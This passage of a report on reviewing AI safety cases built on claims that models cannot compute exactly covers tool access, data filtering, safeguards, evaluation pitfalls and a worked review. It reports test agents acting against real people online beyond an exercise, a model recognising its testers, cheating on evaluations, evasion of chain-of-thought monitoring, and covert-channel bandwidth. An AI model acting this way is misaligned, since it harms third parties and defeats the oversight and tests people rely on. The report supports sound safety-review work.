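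The safeguard can also fail while the inability claim is true. The claim covers only the developer's own model, but the encryption also has to withstand every other model and every human cryptographer. A small company whose model has no ability in cryptanalysis might still have its weights stolen because another company's model found a weakness in the encryption. The small company's own capability tests would not reveal this danger, so it also has to follow discoveries made elsewhere.

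## Accepting, narrowing or replacing the argument

When a safety case relies on a model being bad at exact computation, a reviewer can accept the argument, narrow its conclusion to what the evidence covers, or ask the developer for a different argument. Accepting it is seldom right if people can use the model alongside ordinary software. But the premise still supports the argument if the model is too weak to use tools, or if the deployment provides no tools and the developer can enforce that restriction.

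### Where the premise still holds

An interpreter won't make up for a model's poor arithmetic if the model can't write a working program or make sense of the output. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked like such a model when tools barely raised its score in Naptime, though an unclear prompt may have been part of the reason. A user may be able to write the program instead, but then the user is doing the difficult part and the model adds little. Further training could remove this weakness, so the developer has to demonstrate it by training the model to use tools and then testing it with them.

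Deployments without tools are hard to find, since most chat products show free text to people who could run any code it contains on their own computers. A deployment that would qualify is a pharmacy's telephone line where the model listens to the caller and picks one of 40 recorded messages. Each reply carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information. A program of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, is 8,000 bits, so the model would need about 1,500 replies to pass it to a caller, even if the two had already agreed on a code. If the developer also limits how much hidden working the model can write, the network has to do any exact calculation in a few forward passes, which it does badly.

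This is a control argument that includes the computation premise. The developer needs evidence that the software rejects every output except the 40 messages, that nobody can reach the model by another route, and that a routine update can't add a tool unnoticed.

Publishing the weights makes a no-tools condition impossible to enforce. Someone who downloads the pharmacy's model gets the network without the 40 messages or the limit on working, and can connect it to an interpreter with free software. The developer can't recall the file if somebody writes a much better scaffold a year later. The safety case therefore has to cover any tool a user could attach, for as long as copies circulate. The only remaining argument is that the model is too weak to use tools, and that has to hold after any training other people give it.

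### The boundaries of a test

A developer's evidence for either condition comes from tests. The results mean little unless the testers know what the model could access and whether it could have solved the task. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a case where the testers were wrong about both.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

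The agents didn't break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the tester's other systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, as an attacker would. It hadn't instructed them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. The agents crossed a boundary that the testers had mostly assumed rather than stated. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

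The incident matters for inability arguments even though these models were clearly capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as one it couldn't solve within the rules. If a weaker model had given up on such a task, its failure would have looked like inability in a results table. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. Any calculation of an attacker's chances from repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent.

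The agents also tried to get help from people and from other AI tools. If the model has open internet access, the claim that nothing else in the system supplies exact computation has to cover every person and AI tool the model can contact, and no developer could realistically check them all.

AISI has reported other gaps in test boundaries. In April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified AISI by name, despite countermeasures. A model that can tell who is testing it has more opportunity to sandbag. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually raises a score, which is a cautious error for an inability argument, but the score then doesn't measure the intended skill.

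AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. A real attacker has internet access, and a model may do worse without it, so a reviewer should ask which tools the testers installed to compensate. A reviewer can also reasonably ask for network logs, and for proof that a person or a script completed every task under the conditions the model faced.

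### Measuring inability with a wide margin

The simplest way to replace the premise is to drop the explanation and rely on the measurements. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains the main difficulty, which is that tests establish a lower bound on ability, while a safety case needs an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failed test doesn't establish the limit of what it can do. The developer has to argue for that limit from good elicitation, a realistic budget and a wide gap between the score and the danger level.

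AISI says confidence should fall as that gap narrows, because testers become less sure that the tasks represent the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't sandbagging. A model that solves 2% of the tasks is probably safe even if the threshold is off by a factor of three, but the same error could change the conclusion about a model that solves 40%.

When tests show that a particular model can't do something, that result can hold up well. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and develop parts of exploits, but could not carry out whole attacks by itself against hardened targets. The model's later failures on AISI's Zero Energy range fit this finding. OpenAI's claim didn't depend on any theory about what networks can compute. It also didn't apply to the next model, which OpenAI had judged capable of such attacks by 1 September.

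### Removing dangerous training material

A developer can also try to keep a model ignorant by removing dangerous material from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did badly on tests of that knowledge and about as well as unfiltered models on everything else. They still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore it. Safety training applied after a model has learned the material seldom withstands more than a few dozen steps.

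This makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, but the results vary. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist after filtering in models trained on DNA and proteins, and that common techniques can recover it. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

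Filtering would probably be less effective against hacking, because most of what a hacker needs to know is also what a good programmer needs to know. Suppose removing cyberattack material lowered a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. Its failure rate would double, but it would still solve most of the tasks. If the developer's previous model had scored 40%, the new one would still be much better at hacking.

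A developer who relies on filtering should compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, then try to restore the missing knowledge with as much fine-tuning as the attacker could do. The developer should also test the model with the removed documents, or with a search tool that can find them, because the system may be able to look up in seconds what the network doesn't know. The same gap between network and system undermines the computation premise.

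### Relying on safeguards

If a system can cause serious harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a typical set of safeguards against hacking. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks them against a list of prohibited kinds of help. OpenAI investigates accounts that trigger too many warnings, and approved security professionals can apply for wider access.

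The evidence for safeguards comes from people trying to defeat them, and it applies only to the version they tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using dangerous biology requests that the model should have refused. With the outside classifiers switched off, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers had made up for the missing refusals. A safety case that cited the older model's refusals as evidence about the new one would have been wrong.

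AISI expects arguments from safeguards to keep using some claims about inability, such as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Those claims are also getting weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. A reviewer who has rejected the computation premise should check that no supporting claim still depends on it, such as a claim that the model couldn't encode a hidden message because it is bad at exact computation.

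### How OpenAI's ratings changed

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show the company moving from an argument based on inability to one based on safeguards over about eight months. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a model rated "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model.

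In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI noted that its tests were limited, since the capture-the-flag tasks followed scripted routes and the simulated networks had no defenders. OpenAI therefore treated excellent results on all of its main tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. That is a strict standard for calling a model dangerous, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a rating below High as evidence that a model is harmless.

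GPT-5.6 Sol was still rated High in July. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards before settling the question. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the ability, as an inability argument should. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

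According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the released model, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI was thus rating the model as part of a system, not how well the network calculates by itself. At launch, OpenAI limited the model to defensive work such as checking code for flaws and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

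OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and gave a Critical rating to both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results to support the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A smaller developer whose model is a year behind might still have a good inability argument. But it would need its own measurements, because OpenAI's experience shows that a new model can have a capability that an earlier model lacked only a few months before.

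### Using a checklist of defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The checklist is based on the template by Goemans and colleagues, and several items fit the computation premise closely.

The most important flaw to check for is circularity. For example, a developer might cite an evaluation to show that a model lacks an ability, when the people who built the evaluation had assumed that AI systems lack it. A team makes this mistake if it withholds a code interpreter because it accepts that neural networks are bad at exact computation, and then cites the model's failure as evidence. The transcripts may be accurate and the scoring fair, so a reviewer who checks only those won't find the problem. The remedy is to have someone who doubts the premise choose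 the model's tools.

They also warn against equivocation, or using a term in different senses. In an argument from the computation premise, "the model" often means the bare network in the evidence and the whole product in the conclusion. Their example of confirmation bias is a team that notices its proxy task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one. A team whose proxy task was long multiplication without a tool could do the same. To counter overconfidence, they suggest checking whether similar evaluation methods have missed an ability before. Meta's memory-error tests missed one, so a developer using a similar set-up should expect to be asked about them.

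Barrett and colleagues add a category called contextual doubt, for matters outside the developer's control that affect safety. The user's laptop and a scaffold that a third party publishes later both belong in this category.

In this method, an unresolved doubt, or defeater, leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim above it in the argument tree. If the model has a working code interpreter, the conclusion is therefore unsupported, however strong the evidence about its arithmetic. Which doubts to tackle first depends on how much damage each would do, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to settle. By those standards, the first step should be to switch on code execution and rerun the tests, which takes little work and could refute the whole argument.

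### How much confidence is enough

Barrett and colleagues also tried to put numbers on confidence. They took a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% sure of the whole, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of every part, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

If an argument has seven independent parts and a reviewer is 90% confident in each, confidence in the whole is only 48%. An inability argument based on weak exact computation has three premises, so a reviewer would need about 98.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Few reviewers would be that confident that nothing else in a chat product supplies exact computation.

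The input probabilities are the weak point. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to hold. The answers ranged from 62% to 73%, except for 19% on the possibility that a model schemes its way past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour, but copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also expect developers to remove most of these defeaters with more work. The figures are probably more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether to release a model.

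They recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters too. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One of the people involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that better checking of the final document is enough. They note that in the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. They also object that developers write these cases just before release. In their view, a safety case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is withdrawn. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

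A safety case built on the computation premise is especially open to this objection, because the developer didn't choose the transformer for its weakness at arithmetic and would welcome improvement in the next version. Filtering the training data is a deliberate safety decision, and the developer can explain its purpose and check whether it worked. On Feakins and colleagues' view, this makes filtering a better basis for a safety case than a weakness the developer happened to find, even if the test scores are the same.

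### A worked review

In this invented case, a company wants to release a chat assistant for small businesses, based on a model with 8 billion parameters. The company will keep the weights on its own servers, and the assistant has no code tool. In its safety case, the company claims that the assistant could not help a technical non-expert with $1,000 break into a company's network, because neural networks can't do the exact computation this requires.

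| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Further test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network can't calculate exactly | 3 of 50 twelve-digit products right | The model had to answer at once | Allow 32,000 tokens of working | Narrow to immediate answers |
| The harm needs exact calculation | Analysis of one attack on encryption | Deception and reading code need little arithmetic | List other routes and test them | Reject |
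| Nothing else supplies it | No code tool in the product | Users can run the model's programs themselves | Let testers copy programs out and run them | Reject |
| The system can't do the proxy tasks | 0 of 40 solved, one attempt each | Circular: testers left out tools because of the premise | Add an interpreter, a debugger, a good scaffold and ten attempts | Reject after retest |
| The test was sound | A signed statement from the testers | Nobody had checked that the tasks were solvable | Have a person solve each one; inspect network logs | Accept after checks |
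| Only the company can run the model | Encrypted weights, access records | Theft, or a later decision to publish | Outside security review; written commitment | Accept with conditions |

The original result of 0 out of 40 suggests a success rate below about 7% on tasks of this kind, but only for a model with no tools and one attempt. An attacker would use tools and try repeatedly.

In the retest, the model gets 41 of the 50 products right when it can write out its working. With the tools and ten attempts, it solves nine of the 40 security tasks at least once, or 22.5%. The company's experts had put the danger level at 60%. Because attackers might triple the score, the highest acceptable result is 20%. The model scores well below the danger level but above this limit, so the inability argument fails for help with individual tasks.

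The company also runs the model 20 times on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model never gets past step six, even with the attacker's whole budget for each run, and the transcripts show it repeating the same mistake. This supports the narrower claim that this version of the model can't carry out a whole attack by itself for $1,000. The evidence is a measurement with a wide margin, and it would still support the claim even if the model were perfect at arithmetic.

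The reviewer therefore accepts the narrower claim about whole attacks and asks for safeguards against help with individual tasks. The reviewer will approve the model only after outside testers have tried to get past the filters on the exact version the company will release. This approval would cover only the hosted assistant. If the company published the weights, the filters would no longer protect anyone, so the company would first have to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and show that it still fell below the 20% limit. The model is already above that limit without fine-tuning, so the reviewer would refuse.

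The approval also needs conditions that would reopen the case:

- The company adds a tool, such as code execution, web browsing or a memory that lasts between conversations.
- Somebody publishes a scaffold that clearly improves the model's results on harmless programming work.
- Prices fall by half, so that $1,000 buys twice as many attempts.
- The company changes the weights, the refusal training or the filters, even if the product keeps its name.
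- Someone steals or publishes the weights, in which case the approval ends at once.
- A fixed date passes, which the reviewer sets from the expiry calculation using the shortest plausible doubling time.

The company controls some of these events and can keep a new feature switched off until it has repeated the tests. It doesn't control prices or other people's scaffolds, and it may be slow to notice a change that would end its approval. The conditions should therefore name a person who checks for such changes every month and has the authority to suspend the assistant.
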